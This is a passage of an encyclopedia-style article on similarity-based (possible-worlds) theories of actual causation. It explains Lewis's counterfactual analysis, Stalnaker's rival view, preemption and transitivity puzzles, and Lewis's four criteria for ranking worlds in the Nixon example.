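# Similarity-based theories of actual causation

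## Causes, counterfactuals and possible worlds

Similarity-based theories of actual causation are philosophical accounts of what it is for one particular event to cause another. Philosophers who hold them explain causation in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and how closely those worlds resemble the actual world. Suppose someone throws a rock at a window and the window breaks. To decide whether the throw caused the break, a similarity theorist considers worlds in which the throw never happens. If the window stays whole in the worlds most like ours, the break depended on the throw, and the throw was a cause of it. The American philosopher David Lewis published the best-known version of the theory in 1973. Much of the debate since then has been about what "most like ours" means, and about cases where judgements based on resemblance between worlds don't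 match people's judgements about causes.

Claims about actual causation concern particular events, such as whether this throw broke this window, rather than whether throwing rocks breaks windows in general. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) illustrates the contrast with "The drought caused the famine", which concerns one drought and one famine, and "Drowsy driving causes crashes", which concerns no crash in particular. A general claim can be true when a particular one is false, since a rock may miss. General claims can also be ambiguous. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, pointed out that a sentence of the form "throws cause breakages" could mean that some throw causes some breakage, that every breakage has a throw among its causes, or that every throw causes a breakage. Lewis limited the analysis to particular events, in the everyday sense that includes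 battles, kisses and falls.

Lewis limited his analysis in two further ways. First, he asked only what makes an event one of the causes, so the quarrel that led to the throw might count as well as the throw. He set aside how people single out one event as "the" cause, often because it was unusual or because somebody was to blame for it. Second, the 1973 analysis assumes determinism, meaning that if two possible worlds match exactly up to some moment and differ afterwards, at least one of them violates the actual laws of nature.

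### Hume's definitions and the trouble with regularity

The idea of defining a cause by what would have happened without it goes back at least to David Hume (1748), in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*. Hume first defined a cause as an object followed by another, provided that everything like the first is followed by something like the second. He then restated this "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Lewis treated these as two definitions, one based on regularity and the other on a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so". But Hume meant the counterfactual wording only to repeat the regularity definition, and he gave "another definition" afterwards, that a cause is an object whose appearance always leads the mind to the thought of what follows.

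Regularity and counterfactual accounts of causation are not the same, and *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes Hume's conflation of them as hard to understand. Hume did nothing more with the counterfactual account, and for two centuries most empiricists developed the regularity account. In the modern form of the regularity account that Lewis sketched, a cause is a member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together suffice for the effect, given the laws of nature. More exactly, an event c causes an event e when both occur and some true laws and particular facts jointly imply "if c occurs, e occurs". The laws and facts must not imply by themselves that e occurs, because c would then contribute nothing. The facts alone must not imply the conditional either.

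The throw passes this test. Given the brittleness of the glass, the clear path and the laws of mechanics, the throw guarantees the break. Lewis's complaint was that other things can pass too:

- **Effects.** Shards land on the carpet. If, given the laws and the circumstances, shards could have got there only through the breaking of the window, then their landing guarantees that the window broke. The landing looks like a cause of the break, when it is a result of it.
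- **Side effects**, which philosophers call epiphenomena. The thrower's arm casts a moving shadow on the lawn. If nothing except that swing of the arm could have cast that shadow, the shadow guarantees the swing, and through it the break, though it did nothing to the glass.
- **Preempted backups.** In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy both bear a grudge against a neighbour. Billy offers to do the throwing, and Suzy remains in her own house so that nobody can blame her. Her grudge, together with her readiness to act if he did not, would have been enough for a broken window. The grudge that led to the breakage was nevertheless Billy's.

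Lewis admitted that he could not prove the regularity analysis was beyond repair, but he thought its prospects looked "dark" and that it was time to try Hume's counterfactual definition instead. The standing objection was that counterfactuals were even more obscure than causes. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the rock had stayed on the ground. Without an account of what makes counterfactuals true, philosophers could hardly use them to explain causation or defend that explanation against apparent counterexamples.

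### Ranking worlds by resemblance

Possible worlds supplied the missing account. Mid-twentieth-century logicians had introduced them to state when sentences about necessity and possibility are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* explains that it was natural to read them as ways the world could have been. Lewis came to believe that other worlds exist as concretely as ours does. Most philosophers who use the framework do not share this belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the theory of causation does not require it.

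The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker had already used possible worlds to analyze conditionals in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). He started from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's advice on how to decide whether to believe an "if" sentence, which is to add the "if" part hypothetically to your beliefs and see whether the rest of the sentence then holds. If you already believe the "if" part is false, you must also give up any beliefs that conflict with it, changing no more than consistency requires. To explain when a conditional is true, rather than when to believe it, Stalnaker replaced this adjusted set of beliefs with its rough analogue, a possible world. A conditional is true if its second part holds in a world where the "if" part is true and which otherwise differs minimally from ours.

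The word "minimally" matters because the worlds without the throw include some in which hail smashes the window and others in which glass is as tough as steel. If all these worlds counted, almost no counterfactual about the window would be true. Ranking worlds by their resemblance to ours excludes most of them, because they differ from ours in ways that the absence of a throw does not require.

Lewis took this ranking, the similarity ordering, as the starting point of his theory and did not define it. One world is closer to the actual world than another if it resembles the actual world more, on balance, across all respects of likeness and difference. How to weigh these respects is a separate and complicated question. Lewis thought that some vagueness would always remain, and rightly so, since causal claims are vague too. He did specify the form of the ordering in 1973, with two conditions.

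1. It is a weak ordering. Two worlds may tie, but any two are comparable: either one of them is closer to the actual world or they are equally close.
2. The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is.

Comparability is a stronger requirement than it may seem. If two worlds tie, a third that is very slightly closer to ours than one of them must also be closer than the other, even if the worlds depart from ours in different kinds of ways. Not everyone has accepted this requirement. *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis's 1981 paper, compares his theory with those of Stalnaker and the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock allows both ties and pairs of worlds that cannot be ranked against each other, Lewis allows only ties, and Stalnaker allows neither.

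### Lewis's truth rule

With the ordering in place, Lewis could say when a counterfactual is true. Call a world where A holds an A-world. Then "if A were so, C would be so" is true in the actual world if and only if one of these conditions is met:

- there are no possible A-worlds, in which case the counterfactual is vacuously true; or
- some A-world where C holds is closer to the actual world than any A-world where C does not hold.

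Less formally, making A true with C requires a smaller departure from actuality than making A true without C. If there are nearest A-worlds, the second condition is simply that C holds in all of them.

A counterfactual is vacuously true only when its supposition is impossible. For example, every counterfactual that begins "Had the rock been both thrown and not thrown" is true, whatever follows. This is not a problem for a theory of causes, because ordinary events could have failed to happen, so there are always possible worlds without them.

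Because the actual world must be closest to itself, if A is true, the nearest A-world is our own, and the counterfactual "if A had occurred, C would have occurred" is true just in case C is. For the break to depend on the throw, two counterfactuals must be true. With the throw there would have been a break, and without it there would not. Since both events occurred, the first is automatically true, and only the second needs to be tested. Lewis called this relation causal dependence, and he counted as a cause anything connected to the effect by a chain of such dependences.

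Some philosophers would weaken the requirement and let other worlds be as close to ours as ours is to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* mentions Jonathan Bennett as one of them. The throw would then no longer automatically meet the condition that the window would break if the throw occurred. The throw would fail this condition if, in some world as close as ours, the same throw left the window whole.

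Lewis avoided wording his rule simply in terms of the nearest A-worlds because he saw no reason why there must always be any. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a printed line one inch long. Among worlds where the line is longer than an inch, one where it measures an inch and a half seems closer to ours than one where it measures two inches, one where it measures an inch and a quarter seems closer still, and so on without end. No A-world is nearest, so if the rule required C to hold "in all the nearest A-worlds", any C would pass. Lewis's rule still gives sensible answers. "If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than two inches" comes out true, because the world with the inch-and-a-half line is closer than every world where the line reaches two.

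The same example also raises a problem for Lewis. By his rule, if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than 1½ inches, shorter than 1⅓ inches, shorter than 1¼ inches, and so on through the series. Together these imply that the line would have been both longer than an inch and no longer than an inch. Pollock and Hans Herzberger used similar reasoning to defend the limit assumption, the view that there is always at least one nearest world. Lewis can avoid the contradiction only by denying that infinitely many things which would each have been true would all have been true together, and that denial is hard to believe. Stalnaker replied to the line example that in most conversations such minute differences in length do not count towards similarity.

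### Stalnaker's single world

Stalnaker's theory evaluates a counterfactual at exactly one world. A selection function picks that world, given a supposition A and a starting world, and it must meet four conditions. First, A must be true in the selected world. Second, the function returns an "absurd world", in which every statement is true, including contradictions, if and only if A is impossible. Third, if A is already true in the starting world, the function returns the starting world. Fourth, if B is true in the world selected for A, and A is true in the world selected for B, the two worlds must be the same. Together these conditions order the selected worlds without ties.

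It follows that for any possible supposition A and any C, either C would have been true if A had been true, or C would have been false. Lewis thought this too strong. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are French seems as close to the actual world as one where both are Italian. By Lewis's rule, it is then false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker later replied that the case only shows that similarity is vague. The ordering can be made precise in several acceptable ways, each of which makes one of the two statements true, and nothing settles which statement that is.

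Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support in this dispute, which is still open. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be saying that you would die if you ate it, but on Lewis's theory the second claim does not follow from the first.

### A small table of worlds

Four worlds are enough to show how Lewis's rule works for the rock and the window. The distances below are invented and represent how far each world departs from the actual one. Only their order matters for the rule, so replacing a 3 with 300 would not change any verdict.

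| World | Throw? | Break? | Distance if the pane is sound | Distance if the pane is about to burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| The thrower keeps hold of the rock | no | no | 1 | 3 |
| The thrower keeps hold of the rock and the pane bursts by itself | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| The rock misses | yes | no | 2 | 4 |

For the sound pane, there are two worlds without a throw. The window survives in the one at distance 1 and shatters for no outside reason in the one at distance 3. A no-throw world without a break is therefore closer than any with one, so the counterfactual "if the throw had not occurred, the window would not have broken" is true, and the break depends on the throw.

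Suppose that a fault in the frame had put the glass under such strain that it was going to burst at that moment anyway. For the window to stay whole without the throw, something would also have to relieve the strain, which now departs further from the facts than letting the window break. By the same rule as before, the window would therefore still have broken without the throw, even though the throw and the impact are unchanged. Most people would presumably still say that the rock broke the window, since it hit the glass before the strain could burst it. So causation can seem to be present without dependence, which is one reason why Lewis did not equate the two.

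Lewis and Stalnaker treat ties differently. If both no-throw worlds are at distance 2, then by Lewis's rule it is false that the window would have survived without the throw, so the break definitely does not depend on the throw. For Stalnaker, one of the two worlds must rank first but nothing determines which, so there is no fact of the matter about whether the break depends on the throw.

The ordering also makes some normally safe inferences fail. Adding detail to the "if" clause of a counterfactual can change the conclusion. In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if it were struck, but not if it had been soaked overnight and then struck, because the worlds where it was soaked are further from the actual world. Counterfactuals also cannot be chained together. If J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving head of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had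 been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But it does not follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian. The nearest worlds where he is a communist are ones where he is still an American, and the worlds where he was born a Russian are much further away.

All these examples remove the supposed cause and check whether the effect is also missing from the nearest worlds without that cause. One can also remove the effect and look for what else differs in the nearest worlds without it. In the nearest worlds where the window is unbroken, for example, the thrower kept hold of the rock.

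## Lewis's definition of a cause

Lewis built up his definition of a cause in four steps:

1. For every possible event e there is a proposition, written O(e), that is true in exactly the worlds where e occurs.
2. If c and e are distinct events that both actually occur, then e depends causally on c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred.
3. A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which depends causally on the one before.
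4. An event c is a cause of an event e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e.

Lewis needed the propositions because his truth rule for counterfactuals applies to things that are true or false in a world, and events are neither. Each proposition is about a particular event, not whatever fits its description. If Socrates had fled and a lion had eaten him, a different event would have fitted the words "the death of Socrates", and the proposition that his actual death occurred would have been false.

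Lewis first defined dependence between families of alternatives, and the dependence in step 2 is a simple case of this. For example, what you see depends on the scene in front of you because, for each of many possible scenes, you would have had a matching visual impression. For a single pair of events, each family has only two alternatives, that the event occurs and that it does not.

Some counterfactual dependence is not causal. If the law of gravitation had contained a different constant, the laws of planetary motion would have been different too, but nobody would say that one law caused the others. Lewis hoped that counterfactual dependence is always causal when it holds between distinct particular events.

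### Distinct events and clean removals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two events are distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. Without this requirement, the theory would count many events as causes that are not. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry", because it was part of doing so. Collins, Hall and Paul give another example in *Counterfactuals and Causation* (2004), in which Suzy slams a door. She could not have slammed it without shutting it, so the slamming depends on the shutting, but the shutting did not cause the slamming.

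Artificial events raise another problem. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each shatter a bottle, far apart, and that there is an event that occurs whenever at least one of them throws a rock. Had that event not occurred, both bottles would have stayed whole, so it would be a common cause of the two breakages. Collins and colleagues reply that there is no such event, and they leave the explanation to a theory of events. They don't consider this a special weakness of Lewis's analysis, since a regularity analysis also needs a theory of events. Without one, for instance, it would wrongly count the slamming of a door as a cause of the door's shutting, because the slamming guarantees that the door shuts.

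They do think counterfactual theories have a special problem in deciding what it takes for an event not to occur. Billy and Suzy have a conversation between noon and half past twelve. Would that same conversation have occurred if they had talked about something else, or an hour later, or a hundred miles away? We can't say which world without the conversation is nearest until we decide which worlds contain it.

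Taken literally, the similarity ordering can give the wrong answer about whether a throw caused a window to break. The nearest world without the throw could be one with an almost identical throw, just different enough to be another event. The window breaks in that world too, so the break would not depend on the actual throw. Lewis acknowledged the difficulty in *Causation As Influence* (2000). He replied that people who suppose an event away imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", rather than looking for the very nearest world without it. Collins and colleagues object that it is unclear what a clean excision would be, such as whether it would leave a vacuum where the event happened. In practice, people seem to replace the event with something ordinary. They suppose, for example, that without their conversation Billy and Suzy would have been reading or sitting quietly. That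 may be sensible, but it adds to the theory, because resemblance to the actual world does not by itself pick out those worlds.

### The barometer

Lewis used a barometer to show how a ranking of worlds can give dependence a direction. Suppose the air pressure is normal and a working barometer gives a normal reading. The laws of nature, together with facts about how the barometer works, imply that the reading is high if and only if the pressure is high. Lewis called this kind of connection nomic dependence, meaning dependence by law, and it runs both ways.

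One event can counterfactually depend on another without the second depending on the first. The distances in the table below are again invented. A change in the pressure adds 2 to a world's distance from ours, and a fault in the barometer adds 1.

| Pressure | Reading | Barometer | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | working | 0 (the actual world) |
| normal | high | faulty | 1 |
| high | high | working | 2 |
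| high | normal | faulty | 3 |

If the pressure had been high, the reading would have been high, because the nearer of the two high-pressure worlds has a working barometer. If the reading had been high, however, the pressure would still have been normal, because the nearest world with a high reading is the one at distance 1, where the barometer is faulty. So the reading depends on the pressure, but not the other way around.

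This result holds only if a fault in the barometer is a smaller departure from actuality than a change in the weather. If a fault added 3 instead of 1, the nearest world with a high reading would be one with high pressure, and by Lewis's definition the barometer's reading would be a cause of the air pressure. Lewis thought the fault should rank as the smaller change because a barometer is more localized and more delicate than the weather, so a slight departure from actuality is more likely to upset it.

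Lewis admitted that people do not always rank the worlds this way. If someone said that a higher reading would have been due to higher pressure, he was inclined to agree, and that requires the opposite ranking. He replied that similarity is vague and can legitimately be made precise in several ways. In his view, it is enough if some of these make the dependence run only from pressure to reading, and those are the ones to use for causation. He accepted that the vagueness of similarity "does infect causation, and no correct analysis can deny it." If acceptable rankings differ on which world is nearest, they can also differ on what caused what.

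The barometer also helps to explain why regularity analyses work as well as they do. A connection by law implies counterfactual dependence if the laws and facts behind the connection would still have held under each of the alternatives. The barometer would still have worked if the pressure had been different, so the reading depends counterfactually on the pressure. But it would not have been working if the reading had been different, so it does not follow that the pressure depends counterfactually on the reading. A regularity analysis lacks this condition, so it can count effects as causes.

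### Effects and side effects

Lewis had to show that his theory did not count effects as causes of their own causes. Suppose the laws and the circumstances guaranteed that a certain throw would break a window. It then seems that if the window had not broken, the throw would not have happened. The throw would then depend on the break, so by his definition the break would be a cause of the throw. Lewis called this the problem of effects.

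The problem of side effects is similar. The shadow of the thrower's arm crosses the lawn before the rock reaches the glass. Suppose the swing was bound to cast the shadow and only the swing could have led to the break. It seems that without the shadow there would have been no swing, and so no break. The shadow would then be a cause of the break under Lewis's definition.

An obvious remedy is to stipulate that causes must come before their effects. Lewis gave three reasons for rejecting it:

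- It does not help with side effects, because the shadow does come before the break.
- It rules out in advance some legitimate hypotheses in physics, according to which a cause can come after its effect or at the same time.
- It trivializes any theory that tries to define the forward direction of time as the direction in which causation mostly runs.

Lewis preferred to deny the problematic counterfactuals. Inferring from an unbroken window that nobody threw the rock is backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposed change in the present to a change in its past causes. According to Lewis, in the nearest worlds where the window survives, the thrower still lets go of the rock, but it somehow fails to break the glass. Likewise, in the nearest worlds without the shadow, the arm still swings and the window still breaks.

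Lewis argued that those worlds are the nearest because they share more of their history with ours. A world that departs from ours just before the break matches it perfectly for longer than one that departs before the throw. Departing earlier generally has no advantage to offset this, because it also requires a miracle, an event that breaks the laws of the actual world, though not those of the world where it occurs. Under determinism, any world that matches ours up to a certain moment and then differs must contain a miracle.

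Lewis did not think miracles, or violations of our world's laws, could be ruled out altogether. If the laws are deterministic and can never be broken, then a world that differs from ours even slightly today must also differ from it throughout the past. It would follow that if you had blinked a moment ago, all of history would have been different, which is the sort of conclusion Lewis called absurd. So he treated violations as a matter of degree, and he thought a small miracle could be worth accepting if it let a world match our history for longer. He allowed that in special cases a late departure from our history might need a more severe miracle than an early one, and suggested that these might be cases of backward causation. In 1979 he replaced this rough balancing of laws against facts with four ranked criteria.

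### Early preemption

Cases of preemption show why Lewis did not stop at step 2 and equate causation with dependence. In these cases, one event brings about the effect, but a backup would have done so otherwise. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, describes a trainee assassin on his first mission. His supervisor stands ready to shoot the victim herself if he loses his nerve. The trainee fires, the supervisor does not, and the victim dies.

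The trainee's shot clearly caused the death, but the death does not depend on it, since the supervisor would have fired if he had not. The death does not depend on the supervisor's presence either, since the trainee would have fired without her, so dependence does not distinguish his shot from her presence.

Lewis's solution is to find an event in between. Consider the trainee's bullet when it is halfway to the victim.

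1. The presence of the bullet in mid-air depends on the trainee's shot. If he had not fired, that bullet would not have been there.
2. The death depends on the presence of the bullet. By the time it is in mid-air, the supervisor has already held her fire. If the bullet had been missing at that point, nothing would have killed the victim.
3. So a chain of two dependences leads from the shot to the death, and the shot is a cause of the death.

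No chain of this kind leads from the supervisor's presence to the death, so her presence is not a cause.

The second of these steps works only if backtracking is forbidden. Lewis holds, as he does for the window, that if the bullet had been missing from mid-air, the trainee would still have fired, his shot would somehow have failed to put a bullet there, and the supervisor would still have held back. A backtracking argument would instead conclude that the trainee could not have fired, so the supervisor would have fired and the victim would have died anyway.

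This is another reason not to rely on a rule that causes must precede their effects. Ned Hall points out in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that such a rule can only remove unwanted causes from the list. In the assassins example, backtracking instead destroys a real dependence that the theory needs, and adding more conditions to the definition can't restore it.

Cases like this one are called early preemption because the backup process stops before the main process is complete. The method fails for late preemption, where the backup process is still under way when the effect occurs. Lewis later revised his theory to deal with such cases.

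### Why dependence can fail to carry over

The death can depend on the bullet, and the bullet on the shot, even though the death does not depend on the shot. Four worlds are enough to show how this can happen. The same four also fit a much-discussed example that Hitchcock traces to an early draft by Hall. A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder passes just overhead, and the hiker survives.

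| Distance | The assassins | The hiker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the actual world) | The trainee fires, the bullet flies, the victim dies | The boulder falls, the hiker ducks and survives |
| 1 | The trainee fires, the bullet vanishes, the victim lives | The boulder falls, the hiker does not duck and dies |
| 2 | The trainee does not fire, the supervisor does, the victim dies | No boulder falls, the hiker does not duck and survives |
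| 3 | Neither fires, the victim lives | No boulder falls, the hiker does not duck and dies of something else |

The nearest world in which the trainee does not fire is at distance 2. His bullet is absent there, so the bullet depends on the shot. But the nearest world in which the bullet is absent is at distance 1, where the trainee fires and the supervisor does not. The victim lives there, so the death depends on the bullet. The death does not depend on the shot, because the victim still dies in the world at distance 2.

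Counterfactuals in general can fail to chain in this way. Lewis noted in *Causation As Influence* that a similar inference is valid. Suppose that if P were true, Q would be, and that if P and Q were both true, R would be. Then if P were true, R would be. The assassin example does not satisfy the second condition. If the trainee had not fired and there had been no bullet from his gun, the supervisor would have fired and the victim would still have died.

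Lewis's chains avoid this because the last event in a chain need not depend on the first. Causation is therefore always transitive on his theory, meaning that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. He thought this was correct, writing in 1973 that causation "must always be transitive".

### Did the boulder save the hiker?

But the hiker's four worlds have the same pattern as the assassins'. The hiker's ducking depends on the boulder's fall, and the hiker's survival depends on the ducking, so by Lewis's definition the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. Hitchcock thinks common sense plainly rejects this, and there are many similar examples. In one of Hall's, Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window and rushes to stop her, but he trips over a tree root and she breaks the window. Billy would have stopped her if he had not tripped, and he would not have tripped if he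 had not set out to stop her. Hall calls it "just silly" to conclude, as Lewis's definition requires, that Billy helped to cause the breakage by setting out to prevent it.

Lewis accepted such conclusions, though he admitted some ambivalence. In *Causation As Influence* he described the examples as conflicts between two sides, Black and Red. Black makes a move that would have helped Black if Red had not countered it, but Red counters it and wins. Lewis held that Black's move is a cause of Red's victory and offered three explanations of why people are reluctant to agree.

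- Red might have won sooner or more directly without Black's move. The move therefore prevented one version of the victory while causing another, and people wrongly assume that something that prevents a victory cannot also cause it.
- Moves like Black's generally help Black. This is a fact about such moves in general, and it does not settle what this particular move caused.
- Red would have won anyway, so Black's move made no difference to who won. But anyone who accepts that the trainee's shot caused the death has already agreed that a cause need not make that kind of difference.

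Lewis also appealed to the practice of historians, who trace a chain of events and conclude that the first event caused the last. They have little alternative, because nobody knows much about what would have happened over the following centuries if some early event had not occurred. Collins and colleagues similarly point out that in everyday reasoning, people often defend the claim that c caused e by saying that c caused d, which caused e. If causation were not transitive, people would need to check every link to see whether the inference was safe.

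Some people may also resist Lewis's definition because they are thinking of "the" cause. Lewis set aside the ways people choose it, which he called "principles of invidious discrimination", and he meant his causes to include many that nobody would mention. Hall rejects Lewis's conclusion about cases like the boulder but agrees with him on this. Nobody would mention the Big Bang if asked what caused today's snowfall, but it could still be one of the causes.

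This defence is less convincing for the boulder than for the Big Bang. The boulder is the most noticeable thing in the story, so people are not overlooking it when they deny that it caused the hiker to survive. Hitchcock similarly argues that if people judged causation by looking for chains, they should find the boulder an easier case than the assassin's shot, yet they call the shot a cause at once and refuse to say the same of the boulder. To find the chain in the assassin case, one has to think of a bullet that the story never mentions and imagine it vanishing in mid-air while everything before it stays the same. The hiker's ducking is already part of the story, and it is easy to imagine it not happening.

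Hitchcock concludes that causation is not transitive. He points out that in most ordinary cases where e depends on d and d depends on c, e also depends on c, so it is not surprising that people expect transitivity. The main theoretical reason for insisting on it is that Lewis needed chains to deal with preemption, and Hitchcock offers another way to do that. If the trainee had not fired, and the supervisor had still not fired, the victim would have lived. On this approach, the shot is a cause of the death without needing the bullet as an intermediate step, and the boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival.

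A defender of transitivity can explain away some other counterexamples by looking more closely at the intermediate event. Stephen Yablo's *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* adapts one from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Suzy breaks her wrist skiing and can type but not write by hand. She types a philosophy paper, and a journal publishes it. Her fall seems to have caused the typing, and the typing the publication, but surely the fall did not cause the publication. Paul, in whose version Suzy writes with her left hand, answers that causes and effects are aspects of events. The injury explains why Suzy wrote the paper left-handed, but the journal accepted it because she had written it at all. These are different aspects of the writing, so they do not link the fall to the publication in a causal chain.

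Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, argues that aspects will not solve the underlying problem. Chains that ought to stay separate very often pass through the same event, and if causation is transitive, it is hard to stop everything from causing everything else. Collins and colleagues give an example. Billy adds a chemical to a firework so that it will explode in a particular shade of red, and Suzy lights it. The explosion sets off a detector that responds to that shade, and its noise makes a boy called Zeno cover his ears. Billy's chemical helped to set off the detector but had nothing to do with Zeno covering his ears, although the same explosion led to both. Paul can separate the colour of the explosion from its loudness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same method does not work for the boulder, where the duck that the boulder caused also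 saved the hiker.

Hall's solution is to distinguish two kinds of causation. One is counterfactual dependence, which is not transitive. The other, which he calls production, is transitive and relates an event to whatever it helps to bring about. Ducking saved the hiker only by preventing a collision that would have prevented the hiker from surviving. Hall calls this double prevention and takes it to involve dependence without production. So no chain of production leads from the boulder to the hiker's survival, and the example gives no reason to deny that production is transitive.

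Some cases remain difficult. Collins and colleagues imagine a train heading for a fork, with a woman tied to the line just beyond where the two tracks rejoin. Jill flips a switch, which sends the train down the left track instead of the right, and it kills the woman. The case involves no double prevention. An unbroken series of events runs from the switch to the death, and each is plainly a cause of the next. If production is transitive, Jill's flip of the switch helped to produce the death, although it only changed the train's route.

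## What makes one world more similar than another

The tables so far used invented distances. To decide real cases, a similarity theorist needs an ordering that people can work out without already knowing what caused what. Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals* gave little guidance on how to find one. Bennett (1984) recalls in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that Lewis said he was relying on our everyday notion of overall similarity, which we apply to faces, houses and towns. Bennett and others took this to mean offhand similarity, the resemblance people report when simply asked which of two worlds is more like ours. If that is the right ordering, the theory gets some ordinary counterfactuals wrong.

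### Nixon and the button

The philosopher Kit Fine published the best-known version of this objection in 1975, and Bennett arrived at it independently. Philosophers call it the future similarity objection. It has four premises:

1. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. This is true, or at least we can imagine circumstances in which it is.
2. In fact there is never a nuclear holocaust.
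3. For any world where Nixon presses the button and a holocaust follows, there is another where he presses it and some small change prevents the holocaust. For example, the signal dies in the wire. This other world is much more like ours, because its cities are still standing.
4. By Lewis's truth rule, the counterfactual about Nixon is true only if some world where he presses the button and a holocaust follows is closer to ours than any where he presses it without one.

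The last three premises imply that the counterfactual about Nixon is false, which contradicts the first.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepted the first premise and added details to make it harder to deny: the system is fully automatic and in perfect order, the war plan consists of one big salvo, and nobody can stop it. Since he also kept his truth rule, he had to reject the third premise.

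The problem also arises when the effect is small. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, gives an example in which you make a long journey to an appointment and arrive a minute early. If you had got lost, would you have been on time? The most similar world where you get lost seems to be one where you do so very briefly and otherwise travel much as you did, so the answer seems to be yes. But there may have been an easily missed turning that would have delayed you by an hour, in which case you would probably have been late.

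Causal claims are affected too. Suppose someone drops a cigarette and a whole town burns down. Judged offhand, the most similar worlds where nobody drops it are surely those where something else starts the same fire, because the town is in ruins there too. The fire would then not depend on the cigarette. In general, small events could not make a big difference, because the big difference would come about anyway in the nearest worlds without them.

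### Four worlds where Nixon presses the button

Lewis sorted the worlds where Nixon presses the button into classes and described a typical member of each. He ignored worlds that no one would consider close, such as those where the rockets carry confetti.

The first world matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a tiny miracle happens, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and he presses it. Everything afterwards follows our laws of nature, so the nuclear holocaust occurs. Lewis thought this is the kind of world we have in mind when we say what would have happened, so he needed a similarity ordering that puts it nearest to ours. He worked out what that ordering must be like by comparing the first world with three rivals.

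The second world contains no miracles, so under determinism it differs from ours throughout the past, and the differences need not get smaller the further back one goes. Lewis cites Bennett's remark that counterfactuals would be useless if worlds like this were nearest, because we know far too little to work out which counterfactuals are true. Lewis concludes that "a lot of perfect match of particular fact is worth a little miracle."

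The third world is the one Fine had in mind. It begins like the first, but just after Nixon presses the button, a second small miracle makes the signal vanish, and there is no holocaust. Life then goes on much, but not exactly, as it does in our world. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying an image of his finger is on its way into space. Lewis suspected that such differences would grow. For example, Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious and affect a few hundred of their millions of readers differently, some of whom would then make different decisions at crucial moments. Lewis's argument does not rely on this growth, though Bennett thinks it makes the resulting ordering look more natural. The argument requires that an approximate match, however close, not outweigh even one small miracle.

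In the fourth world, the signal vanishes along with every other trace. The sweat returns to Nixon's fingertip, his memories change, the wire cools without warming anything around it, and the magnetized grains on the tape rearrange into ordinary noise. From then on, this world matches ours perfectly. But erasing each kind of trace takes a different kind of violation of the laws, so erasing them all requires a big miracle made up of many different small ones. Lewis concluded that avoiding a big miracle matters more to similarity than even a perfect match throughout the future. In 1979 he described big miracles as both widespread and diverse, but he later told Bennett that he no longer required them to be widespread.

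### The four weights

From these comparisons Lewis derived four criteria of similarity, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big miracles, which violate the laws in many different ways.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, simple, local miracles.
4. Approximate match counts for little or nothing, even in matters that people care about a great deal.

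Lewis left open whether approximate match should have a little weight or none, and the choice matters for bets on coin tosses. Bennett restates the weights as a strict ranking, in which a lower criterion matters only if two worlds tie on all the higher ones. Under this ranking, the four Nixon worlds compare as follows.

| World | Big miracle? | Perfect match with our world | Small miracles | Holocaust? |
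|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | no | until just before the button is pressed | 1 | yes |
| Second | no | at no time | 0 | yes |
| Third | no | until just before the button is pressed | 2 | no |
| Fourth | yes | always, except for a short gap | 1, besides the big one | no |

The first criterion rules out the fourth world as the nearest, and the second criterion rules out the second world. The first and third worlds tie on both criteria, but the third contains an extra small miracle, so the first world is nearest and the counterfactual about the holocaust is true.

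The same method works for the rock and the window. In one world without the throw, a few neurons misfire, the thrower keeps hold of the rock, and the window stays whole. In another, the thrower also keeps hold of the rock, but a second small miracle shatters the pane. This second world resembles ours in having broken glass on the carpet, but there is no rock among the pieces and the thrower does not remember throwing one. The match is therefore only approximate and does not make up for the extra miracle. A perfect match would take a big miracle, because the rock would have to appear on the carpet and everyone who saw the throw would have to acquire a false memory of it. The window is therefore whole in the nearest worlds without the throw, so the break depends on the throw.

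If the pane was about to burst anyway, the same weights give the opposite result. Without the throw, the pane bursts by itself, and saving it would take another miracle, so the world where it bursts is closer. The invented distances gave the same order.

The weights also give Lewis a better reason for his answer about the barometer. In 1973 he said that a fault in the barometer was a smaller departure from actuality than a change in the weather because barometers are localized and delicate. Now he can appeal to perfect match. A miracle inside the barometer can happen just before the reading, so the whole world can match ours until then. Higher air pressure would require a departure that begins earlier and covers a larger region.

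### Are all four needed?

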